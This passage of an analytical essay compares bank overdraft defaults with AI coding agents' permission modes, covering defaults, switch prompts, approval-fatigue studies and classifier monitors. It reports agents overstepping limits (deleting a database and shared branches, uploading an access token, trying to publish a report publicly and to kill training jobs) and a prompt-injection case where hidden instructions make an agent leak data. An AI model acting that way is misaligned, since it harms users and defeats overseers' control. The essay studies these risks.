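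By a rough calculation, the cap would have saved the typical heavy overdrafter who had opted in slightly more than declining coverage, without requiring any decision. In the study by Low and colleagues, that customer paid 18 fees a year after refunds, so a bank charging $5 instead of $34 would have saved them $522 (18 × $29). A similar customer who had not opted in paid $442 less in fees. The calculation assumes that banks would have kept paying the same overdrafts at $5 each. Evidence from the state fee caps that ended in 2001 suggests that some banks would have covered fewer overdrafts or closed the accounts of risky customers.

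The assumption was never tested because the cap, due to take effect in October 2025, was repealed that May, when President Trump signed a repeal passed by Congress. Congress used a law that lets it overturn recent regulations and prevents an agency from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorizes it. The repeal did not change the 2009 rule, which still requires banks to get consent for fees on card overdrafts and still does not limit the fee.

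## 2025 and 2026: how users of AI agents leave the ask-first setting

A regulator set the overdraft default, and banks then asked customers to leave it. The maker of an AI agent controls both steps, choosing the setting a new user starts with and designing the screen where the user can change it. It can also change the default for everyone through a software update. In 2026, Anthropic and Cursor invited users of their coding agents to leave the ask-first setting and also changed the default itself. As of September, OpenAI still recommended asking first in its ChatGPT desktop app.

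### What an agent does before it asks

Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which write and change software for a developer. When the developer makes a request, such as fixing a failing test, an AI model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command. The agent's software carries it out, and the model reads the result and proposes the next action. These agents often run on the developer's own computer, close to passwords, access keys and live systems, as Gomes and McPeak point out in Cursor's research post *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*.

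An approval prompt interrupts this loop. It shows the proposed action and waits for the user to accept or reject it. Often the user can also accept it and stop further prompts of the same kind. Products differ in how much triggers a prompt, and most offer several settings:

- The agent asks before nearly every action that could change something. Anthropic calls this Manual mode in its coding agent, Claude Code.
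- The agent works freely inside a sandbox, a set of limits that the computer's operating system enforces, and asks before going outside it. The limits usually confine it to the project folder and cut off the internet.
- The agent runs actions on a list the user has approved and asks about the rest.
- A second AI model, called a classifier, reviews risky actions in the user's place and blocks those it judges dangerous.
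- The agent runs everything, with no prompts and almost no checks.

A classifier mode and a mode without checks are both auto-approve modes, because the agent acts without the user's approval. But they protect the user very differently, so it matters which one a person moves to when leaving the ask-first setting.

### Where new users start

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation as of November 2026, current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode, which uses a classifier, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another mode. Organizations that Anthropic has set up to handle US health data still start in Manual mode.

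Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts in a sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood in May 2026, describes a standard setting called "Auto", in which Codex edits files and runs commands in the project folder by itself but still asks before it changes anything outside the folder or uses the network. If Codex finds when it starts that the folder isn't under version control, which keeps earlier copies of files so that people can undo changes, it recommends a read-only mode instead.

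The ChatGPT desktop app has the same boundary. OpenAI's *Permission modes* advises starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks.

Cursor's *Run Modes* describes Auto-review, the product's classifier mode, as the "safest useful setup for most people". Actions on the user's approved list run immediately, and other commands run in a sandbox where possible. The classifier reviews the rest. If it blocks an action, the agent can try another approach or ask the user.

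Outside coding, *Run modes*, apparently a copy of Microsoft's documentation for its Azure SRE Agent, describes an agent that manages cloud services and can, for example, restart one that is low on memory. The agent as a whole starts in Review mode, but each incident response plan and scheduled task starts as Autonomous unless its creator chooses otherwise. The documentation recommends Review for incidents in live systems, but the plan's creator has to select it.

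| Product | Starting setting | Steps to fewer checks, and the warning | Does the product propose a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | Auto mode, with a classifier | A launch flag or settings file turns off nearly all checks, and a dialog asks the user to accept responsibility | Yes, it invites users in Manual mode to switch to auto mode |
| Codex, May 2026 | Asks before leaving the project folder or using the network | A permissions menu or a launch flag; the documentation marks full access "not recommended" | It recommends a starting mode for each folder |
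| ChatGPT desktop app, September 2026 | Same boundary as Codex | The user enables a mode in settings, then picks it from a menu; Auto-review "can make mistakes" | No, OpenAI recommends asking first |
| Cursor, November 2026 | Auto-review, with a sandbox and a classifier | A settings menu offers Run Everything, for people who "accept the risk" | Yes, it has invited users of the approved list to switch to Auto-review |
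| Azure SRE Agent | Review for the agent, Autonomous for each plan or task | The creator picks the level of autonomy | The default for plans and tasks is already Autonomous |

### Users who look for the switch

For a long time, Claude Code users who tired of permission prompts had two main alternatives, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. One was to set up a sandbox, which took work to maintain. The other was to start the program with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag. The first time someone does this, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. The program closes if they decline. If they accept, it saves the answer in their settings and doesn't show the dialog in later sessions.

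OpenAI uses similar warning names. The Codex flag that removes both the sandbox and the prompts is `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, though it also has the short form `--yolo`. The Codex app has a permissions menu directly below the text box, so full access is much easier to find there than on the command line.

Leaving the ask-first setting takes more steps in the ChatGPT desktop app. Auto-review and full access do not appear in the permissions menu until the user turns them on in the app's settings. Turning one on adds it to the menu but doesn't activate it or change existing chats, so the user still has to select it.

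Anthropic also made users look for auto mode at first. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the feature as a research preview, an early version that the company was still testing. Developers had to turn it on with a launch flag and then reach it with a keyboard shortcut. In the desktop app, they first had to enable it in settings.

Many people leave the ask-first setting without changing modes. A user can tell an agent always to allow commands that begin with a certain word, and some choose `python`. Python is a general programming language, so an agent with this permission can do almost anything by writing a short program. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command starting with "python". It also describes a settings file that always let Codex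 start another copy of Codex with its checks turned off. A count based only on selected modes would still place these people in the ask-first setting.

### Invitations to switch

Claude Code offers users a switch to auto mode at the moment they might be most annoyed by a prompt. When it asks a user in Manual mode to approve a command, one of the answers is "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and stops routine prompts for the rest of the session. Users get a similar choice when they review a plan the agent has drawn up. They can approve the plan and use auto mode, approve it and check each edit, or keep planning.

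Anthropic also asks users who have chosen a different default whether they want to make auto mode their permanent starting setting. It asks once, and if they decline, Claude Code leaves their setting unchanged.

Cursor's invitation to leave the ask-first setting required less of a decision. *Run mode not respected*, a June 2026 complaint by Paul_Boudreaux on Cursor's forum, describes what happened after he set the agent to run only commands on his approved list. The prompt for any other command now included a box labeled "Enable Auto-review", which Cursor had already ticked. If he clicked Run with the box ticked, he approved that one command and also changed his setting for all later work.

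The reply on the company's behalf called the box "an intentional nudge" to introduce the new mode. It conceded that consent wasn't clear enough when the box was ticked in advance and one approval changed a global setting. Users could untick the box, and Cursor would then stop ticking it, or they could choose "Stop suggesting Auto-review" from a menu. Under the Federal Reserve's overdraft rule, a pre-ticked box did not count as consent.

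At least one other user did not understand why his setting kept returning to Auto-review. In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a later thread on the same forum, he reported changing it back at least ten times since June 30. The explanation was again the ticked box, and pressing Enter on the prompt had the same effect as clicking Run. Another reply for Cursor said Auto-review was safer for most people on the approved-list setting, who "simply click Run on every command". One participant said he could not see the ticked box, so the explanation may not cover every case.

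Cursor's defense depends on whether Auto-review is safer than inattentive clicking, which is an empirical question. Even if it is, the users who most wanted to approve commands themselves could lose that control by approving a command.

### Makers that changed the default

On May 22, 2026, Cursor stopped offering new users its strictest mode, Ask Every Time, and on May 29 it released Auto-review as the recommended default. New users who want to approve every command can still choose the approved-list mode and leave the list empty, but they have to work this out or read the documentation.

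Anthropic made its change more openly and in stages. According to its post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it announced on August 7 that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Claude Code automatically switched people who had never chosen a default and showed them a notice. Large business customers kept the old default at first so that their administrators could review the change, but by November the new one applied to interactive sessions on every plan. In an October 22 update to the post, the company said it would make auto mode the default in most other Claude apps the following week for Pro, Max and Team subscribers.

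Anthropic also stopped counting the classifier's extra computing against these subscribers' allowance, so auto mode no longer used more of it than Manual mode did. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves.

The new default is in one way stricter than the setting some people had before. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends very broad permissions, such as the one for all Python commands, and sends those commands to the classifier. This would add a check for users who had allowed nearly everything in Manual mode, though users who had read each prompt would lose that review.

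### Who switches, and how often

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of all interactive Claude Code use by people who signed up after September 19, 2025, when users still had to approve each action by default. The Greek Courier reposted it as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to *The human in the loop illusion*, a commentary on the study in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the figure exceeded 40 percent.

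Anthropic reads the rise as trust building steadily with experience. It also notes that some users may have been adjusting the product to their preferences as they learned what it could do. A selection effect is a third possibility. Anyone who reached 750 sessions between late September and the end of February averaged more than four a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have disliked prompts from the beginning, while those who were nervous about the agent may have used it less. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first session to their 750th.

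Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, gives an interruption rate of 5 percent at around ten sessions and about 9 percent for experienced users. These users may have stopped approving actions in advance and instead watched the work, halting it when it went wrong. They may also have given the agent harder tasks that went wrong more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, says the trends probably reflect more ambitious tasks and a better product as well as trust.

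In the August announcement, Anthropic gave newer figures from before the default changed. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks. About 62 percent of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. As of June, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing certain commands without a prompt, and this share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Anthropic also reported that 5 percent allowed any command and another 43 percent had rules like the Python one, but it did not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly half had effectively stopped being asked. If they are shares of those who had written a rule, about a quarter of all users had.

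These numbers and the February ones can't be read as a trend, because the earlier study counted sessions in which the user approved everything automatically, while the later figures count how sessions start and what users have ever done. Both show that a protective default can lose many users if it interrupts them all day, even with no commercial campaign against it, although the product did offer "don't ask again" on its prompts.

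OpenAI has published usage figures only for its own employees. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, that employees used in the Codex desktop app. People who leave agents running for hours use more tokens, so this does not mean that most employees used the mode. Unlike outside users, the employees also had colleagues who built Auto-review and a security team that had approved it.

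Independent data are scarcer and don't measure approval settings. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* counted 230 changes written by agents that projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, accepted between May 7 and June 5, 2026. No human reviewer had signed off on 44.3 percent of them. The share with human sign-off ranged from 33.3 percent for Claude Code to 87.5 percent for Cursor. These reviews happen after the agent has finished, and somebody working alone may read the code without recording a review. A project could also require approval for each command and then accept the result unread. The count therefore shows only how often people leave a formal record of checking an agent's work.

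No public data show whether invitations cause people to switch. The makers have not published how many Cursor users moved to Auto-review by clicking Run with the box ticked, how many later moved back, or how many Claude Code users accepted the one-time offer. Those counts alone would not show the effect of invitations, because some people would have switched without one. Cursor could test this by randomly assigning users to see a ticked box, an empty box or no box, then comparing their settings a month later. TCF's comparison of two ways to ask for overdraft consent became public only because the CFPB sued the bank.

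It is also unknown whether the people who switch are those with the most to lose. The makers' figures divide users only by experience, if at all, and do not show whether a person in an auto-approve mode was working on a hobby project or a company's customer database, or whether that person could have recognized a dangerous command if the agent had asked.

### Do people read the prompts?

Makers of AI agents justify leaving the ask-first setting mainly by citing approval fatigue, in which users stop reading prompts after seeing too many. Gomes and McPeak make this argument for Cursor. Trębacz and colleagues make it for OpenAI and add that frustrated users switch to full access, where the sandbox no longer blocks anything.

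Claude Code's users accepted 93 percent of prompts when Anthropic first described auto mode, and 97 percent by August. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many people click without reading. But careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. OpenAI's Auto-review, which examines every request it receives, approved 99.1 percent of them in a sample of internal work. A better comparison is Anthropic's finding that users reject 39 percent of whole plans, so people evidently do push back when the question seems to deserve it. However, a plan is easier to disagree with than a single command, since a user may reject it merely because they would have done the work differently.

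Anthropic therefore ran an experiment. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands. Its published totals imply the following split:

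| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89 percent. Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

This is the strongest evidence of approval fatigue that the makers have published, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. It probably exaggerates how careless people are in their own work. The testers had none of their own code at risk and were being paid to finish a task. Some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Even early in the session, before much fatigue could have built up, they missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so lack of interest or knowledge must explain much of the result. A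 fairer test would plant the same kind of harmless but dangerous-looking commands in the real projects of consenting developers.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so people doing riskier work may have been more likely to keep Manual mode. Because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, auto mode would also look safer than it was if the safety systems flagged its sessions more readily for minor matters. Anthropic does not report how many sessions were flagged in each mode or what share of all sessions they made up.

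Earlier, Anthropic had been more cautious about comparing auto mode with a person. Auto mode's classifier has two stages. A fast filter flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower check reconsiders what the filter flags. Neither stage receives the agent's own explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless ones. The slower check reduced this to 0.4 percent, but the full system also let through more of the dangerous actions than the filter alone.

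The classifier missed 17 percent (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed change does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step back for people who approved each action carefully.

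The August claim that auto mode equals or beats manual review on every measure is about the average user, so it doesn't contradict this. A single default therefore cannot suit both groups, and a careful reviewer who accepts the new default without noticing may end up with less protection than before.

The August announcement also included tests of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode, compared with 5.83 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against the newest Claude models with permission checks turned off, so the models themselves provided most of the protection in this test and auto mode added very little.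 OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test. The independent developer Simon Willison, who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster in 2026, wrote that he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem for its users.

### Damage without an approval

The clearest report of damage after an unwanted switch comes from the Cursor user who kept changing his setting back. He wrote that the agent had started running commands without his approval and that one of them deleted a database. Nobody has publicly verified this. In its reply, the company explained why the setting had changed and advised him to keep backups, but did not examine the deletion. If his account is correct, he had chosen a setting that should have stopped the command and lost it through a box he had not noticed.

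Anthropic has described incidents from its log of its agents' mistakes. In one, an agent misunderstood an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code store. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A third agent tried to make structural changes to a live database. Anthropic attributes the incidents to agents being too eager to finish the job. They show what an agent can do when nobody stops it, but they are not evidence that an auto-approve mode was the cause, because Anthropic does not state which permission mode each agent was in.

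Anthropic also reports near misses in auto mode, which its own staff use by default. When an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Another agent, in a long session, tried to stop processes across about two thousand computing units and queued deletions that would have ended AI training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier blocked both attempts. Anthropic chose these examples to show the classifier succeeding, and it does not publish the corresponding list of dangerous actions that the classifier allowed.

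No maker has published how often damage occurs in each mode, per session or per action. OpenAI comes closest to describing ordinary use, with an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside the company. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, which needed no approval. Auto-review examined the other 720, approved 713 and rejected seven. After the rejections, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times. The breakdown does not show whether any of the 713 approved actions, or any inside the sandbox, did harm that the user would have prevented.

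## How far the overdraft case carries over to auto-approve modes

Bank customers who kept the overdraft default spent no time on it and paid no fee when a card was declined. An agent's ask-first setting interrupts the user every day. It also protects only users who read the approval prompts and can tell what each action will do, whereas a bank declined the card whether or not the customer understood the rule.

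Leaving the ask-first setting may therefore be a good decision, even for a user who decides in a hurry. Willis's four conditions (a firm opposed to the default, access to the customer, a confusing choice and uncertain preferences) help predict whether people will leave a default, but they don't settle whether people should, which is the harder question with agents.

### What makers gain

Banks earned fees from the overdrafts that the default would have prevented, whereas an agent maker earns nothing when its agent deletes a database. The maker earns money from use, and an agent that doesn't stop to ask gets more use. Anthropic says auto mode makes its models more practical to leave running for hours. Customers who pay by the amount of text a model processes will pay more for those hours. On a flat subscription, the extra work uses the maker's computing power, and the maker gains only if the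 customer stays subscribed longer or moves to a bigger plan. Anthropic's decision to stop charging subscribers for the classifier suggests that it expects such a gain, though it may also want fewer people to run agents with no checks.

Makers also have something to lose when an agent does damage. Overdraft customers seldom compared fees, but developers can easily compare agents. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 91.1 percent used at least two. A maker known for destroying people's work would probably lose customers quickly. But a maker's reputation suffers only from damage that people notice and trace to the agent, and a leaked password may cause harm months later.

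Willis's claim that a firm will pursue the people whom the default would help most only partly carries over to agents. Banks pursued heavy overdrafters because each extra fee was income for the bank and a loss for the customer. An agent maker has most to gain from its heaviest users, whose agents carry out the most actions. These users encounter dangerous actions more often, but auto-approval also saves them more time. The users with the most to lose are those whose agents can reach valuable systems, and a maker has no special reason to target them.

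### Who controls the setting

Banks had to reach customers by letter, by telephone or in a branch. An agent maker's own software displays the prompt, so the maker decides how to word the question and when to offer a way to turn auto-approve off.

A maker may not need to persuade anyone to turn on auto-approve, because no law sets an AI agent's starting mode. The maker can change that mode in an update, as Cursor and Anthropic did in 2026. The closest parallel to these changes is the period before 2010, when most banks with automated overdraft programs enrolled customers automatically. The 2010 campaign is a better guide to how makers treat people who have chosen to approve actions themselves, or whose product still starts that way. Once an agent starts in an auto-approve mode, users who do nothing stay in it, which benefits the maker. The people at risk are those who would rather be asked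 but never open the settings menu.

### What users understand and want

Switching an agent to auto-approve mode covers every later action, including kinds the user hasn't imagined, much as one overdraft opt-in covered every later card purchase. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73 percent said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. One interviewee had approved an action and then watched the agent do something other than what they expected.

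Approval prompts can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and files, and links 80 of them to auto-approval and 31 to prompts that told the user too little. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. The paper concludes that frequent and uninformative prompts drive users to choose "always allow". Its counts don't show how often auto-approval leads to trouble, because they leave out sessions that nobody reported.

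Even a complete and accurate permission prompt can mislead. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the prompt shows that the file contains the raw rows the user wanted to keep back.

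Confusion therefore affects people who stay in the ask-first setting as well as people who leave it. Overdrafts were different, because the default protected even customers who misunderstood it.

People have fairly firm preferences about the extremes of agent access. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1 percent of respondents were more willing to let an agent read than to grant it other kinds of access. 61.7 percent would never allow access to sensitive data, and 56.1 percent would never allow full control of the machine.

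They are much less settled about particular cases. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. Another group first set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

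The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked them about actions that went too far, they approved two thirds. Their blocking rate for these actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided everything case by case. Some of the approvals may have been reasonable, since one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also added people to the rule-setting group after random assignment had ended. Still, the result suggests that a person who wants to be asked has not necessarily decided to say no.

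### What an approval prompt is worth

An example with made-up but plausible numbers shows when the prompts are worth their cost. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day, each prompt takes 10 seconds, and the user's time is worth $60 an hour. Turning the prompts off saves

100 × 10 ÷ 3,600 × $60 = $16.67 a day,

or about 17 cents per prompt. Suppose also that one action in 100,000 is harmful and that the user would catch one in ten of those. Each prompt then has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing harm, and it pays for itself only if a harmful action costs at least

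$0.1667 ÷ (1/100,000 × 1/10) ≈ $167,000.

Few accidents on a hobby project cost that much, but losing a company's customer database could cost far more.

The number of prompts per day does not affect this threshold. Someone who sees 200 prompts instead of 100 saves twice as much time by turning them off and takes on twice the risk. Heavy use alone is thus no reason to keep or drop the prompts, unless it makes the user careless.

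Careful reading lowers the threshold. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, the median decision took 16.3 seconds and people approved 55.0 percent of the unsafe requests. The best of the four designs showed the user's original instruction and what the pending action would do when combined with earlier steps. With that design, decisions took 33.2 seconds and people approved 24.2 percent of the unsafe requests.

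Removing the safest prompts also lowers the threshold. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut prompts by 84 percent. The last row of the table assumes that the sandbox makes all the unprompted actions harmless, so every harmful action falls among the remaining 16 prompts.

| Situation | Seconds per prompt | Harmful actions caught | A harmful action must cost at least |
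|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 10% | $167,000 |
| After 50 or more prompts, at the rate of Anthropic's testers | 10 | 5% | $333,000 |
| Conventional prompt, Hossain and colleagues | 16.3 | 45% | $60,000 |
| Best prompt, Hossain and colleagues | 33.2 | 75.8% | $73,000 |
| Approving every action, Yan | 7.9 | 59.6% | $22,000 |
| Starting example with a sandbox | 10 | 10% | $27,000 |

The best prompt does slightly worse than the conventional one on this measure because it takes twice as long. The extra 17 seconds are worthwhile only if a harmful action costs more than about $91,000. The best prompt also made people refuse more legitimate requests (14.2 against 8.3 percent), an effect the table leaves out.

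Both experiments probably make prompts look more effective than they are. People should have refused half of the requests in one study and seven of 18 in the other, and people check more carefully when bad requests are common. Anthropic's testers, who each saw only one dangerous command, caught 13.6 percent of those commands.

The table compares using prompts with having no check at all. Prompts look much worse when compared with an auto-approve mode that has a classifier. Anthropic's testers rejected only six of 1,053 dangerous commands that the classifier would have allowed. If a user kept the classifier and also read every prompt, the reading would be worthwhile only if a harmful action cost at least about $2.9 million. This threshold assumes the user is as inattentive as the average tester, and it would be much lower for someone who reads carefully.

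Turning off the prompt also has benefits beyond the time saved answering it. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, users of auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. If auto mode caused the whole increase, and 25 percent more pull requests were worth 25 percent of a $480 working day, the gain would be $120 a day and the threshold would be $1.2 million. But developers who produce a lot may be the ones who choose auto mode, so selection could explain much of the difference.

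But the example counts only harmful actions, while developers mostly step in for more ordinary reasons. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compares the fixed effort of reviewing every action with the effort of finding a mistake at the end and redoing the work. Its participants wanted some checks along the way but accepted fewer when the agent was accurate. A few well-placed checkpoints could therefore catch a misunderstanding with less effort than a prompt for every command.

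A user may turn off prompts that are worth keeping if other people bear most of the damage. Suppose the user bears only a tenth of it and the rest falls on an employer or on customers whose data leaks. A user who considers only their own loss will keep the prompts only if the total damage would reach $1.67 million. In the starting example, an accident that costs $500,000 in total would justify the prompts, but the user would turn them off because their own loss would be only $50,000.

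Overdraft fees fell almost entirely on the account holder, so the case for the 2009 rule depended on customers making mistakes about their own interests. A rule about agents would not need that argument, because even a perfectly informed developer could put other people at risk by turning off the prompts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 49.3 percent of respondents worked on projects with sensitive data and 32.0 percent on systems whose failure could injure people or disrupt operations.

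### What the overdraft case predicts

Opt-in rates among heavy overdrafters varied widely between banks. If agents follow this pattern, whether users switch to auto-approve modes will depend more on the company that makes the agent than on what the users need. Two agents with similar users but different opt-in screens should then have very different shares of users in those modes.

The best test of the prediction is to look at people who use several agents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 73.8 percent of developers used at least three. The prediction is wrong if the same developers let every product act freely on a hobby project and make every product ask for approval on a live system.

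The evidence so far is indirect. Wu and colleagues studied how much autonomy people gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation and differences between kinds of work only 2.1 percent, so developers apparently do not adjust autonomy much to the task. But the kind of work is a crude measure of need, and the analysis did not separate developers' temperaments from the products they used. Some people do report adjusting, with 30.8 percent in the survey by Salerno and colleagues saying they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

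Requiring people to choose may have raised switching among new bank accounts. If the same holds for AI agents, more new users should end up in an auto-approve mode when setup requires them to pick a mode than when it leaves them in ask-first mode. A maker could test this by randomly assigning new users to the two setups, and equal shares in auto-approve modes a month later would refute the prediction. The prediction applies only to products that start by asking. Where an agent starts in an auto-approve mode, as Claude Code now does, a forced choice would probably move some people toward approving actions themselves.

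If the overdraft case carries over, heavy users should also be the first to switch to auto-approve. Anthropic's February figures on experienced users are consistent with this. The prediction would be wrong if Anthropic tracked people from their first session and found that those who saw the most approval prompts switched no sooner than others.

Even if the heaviest agent users are the most likely to switch to auto-approve, that is weaker evidence of a failed default than the same pattern was for banks. Heavy overdrafters were the people the default would have helped most. Heavy agent users save the most time by switching, but they also tire of reviewing actions, so they might switch because it makes sense or because they are worn down.

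A more revealing prediction is that users whose agents could do the most damage are at least as likely to switch to auto-approve as anyone else. The prediction would be wrong if people with access to live customer data stayed in the ask-first setting clearly more often than hobbyists who used the agent just as much. One worrying sign is that, in Wu and colleagues' study, the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems approved requests without close review more often than other respondents did for six of seven types of action.

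Developers who knew about the risks did not report reviewing more closely either. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. But these figures are self-reported, and they describe how much attention developers pay to prompts, not which mode they choose.

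### Carrying over Willis's remedies

Willis considered several ways to make a protective default hold and found problems with all of them. She started from the premise that people who do nothing must keep the default. An agent that has stopped to ask cannot fully meet this condition, because the work waits until the user answers. But its maker can ask about the command and the setting separately, so that clicking Run runs the command and changes nothing else. European data protection law similarly requires a request for consent to the use of personal data to be "clearly distinguishable from the other matters" (quoted by Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar). A similar rule for agents would rule out a pre-ticked box like Cursor's.

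Willis thought such a rule was necessary but too weak, since many frequent overdrafters who never faced a forced choice had opted in anyway. For agents, lawmakers would also have to choose which setting to protect. If a classifier catches more harmful actions than the average user does, a law that fixed ask-first as the default could make many people less safe.

*Repeated requests* are easier to limit. Willis points to a US tax rule under which a tax preparer may ask a customer only once for permission to use tax information for marketing. Anthropic's one-time offer to change a user's default works this way, but the option to switch to auto mode within an approval prompt may appear many times a day. Willis's alternative was to keep sending the same messages to people who had already agreed, so that agreeing would not stop the messages. An agent could likewise periodically ask people in auto-approve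 modes whether they want to switch back. The objection to allowing only one request is that the product keeps changing, so someone who declined an early version might want to hear that the classifier has improved.

Willis also suggested making people spend time in the default before they can leave it, though she objected that this harms people who are better off outside it and comes close to a mandate. With agents, the waiting period would also teach users little about the danger. At 100 prompts a day and one harmful action in 100,000, a user has about a 3 percent chance of meeting at least one in 30 days. Most would see only harmless requests and learn to expect them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and one interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

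Willis also considered a default that returns after each use, such as a rule requiring consent before every overdraft. The ask-first setting already works like this. She expected firms to respond by making agreement a habit, and Claude Code's users already approve nearly every prompt without any such effort by its maker. A milder version would let an auto-approve mode last for one task or one session before it returned to asking. With fewer requests, the user could give each one more attention, but would still have to judge at the start what the agent might do later.

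A third party between the firm and the customer could help more with agents than with overdrafts. Willis considered a government registry or a compulsory meeting with an adviser, but worried about the expense. Many agent users already have a third party, their company's administrator. Anthropic lets administrators set the starting mode for everyone or disable auto mode. An administrator usually knows more about the risks than an individual user does, and works for the organization that would bear much of the damage.

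But administrators also want the work done. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Gusto, another customer, adopted it because permission fatigue was pushing engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Freelancers have no administrator. Together with other independent developers, they made up 32.5 percent of respondents in the survey by Wu and colleagues.

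*Limits on framing* would govern what makers may say about each mode. Mode names are one candidate for such limits, as product names were for overdraft. The "Auto" setting in Codex and auto mode in Claude Code work differently despite their similar names. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes Cursor's "Auto-Run" as a mode that can skip all approvals. Standard names would make these modes easier to compare.

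Willis saw two obstacles to such rules. First, standard terms restrict the products that firms can offer, and agent modes change within months. Second, US restrictions on commercial speech must directly advance a substantial government interest and burden no more speech than necessary. She doubted that a ban on persuasive wording could pass this test, because it is not clear that any particular phrase makes people opt out.

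A rule could instead specify what a prompt must show. Hossain and colleagues propose that the prompt quote the user's original instruction, name the exact action, state the combined effect of that action and earlier steps, and link to the evidence. Their experiment is too small to support a legal requirement. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with their design than with a plain log of the same facts, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

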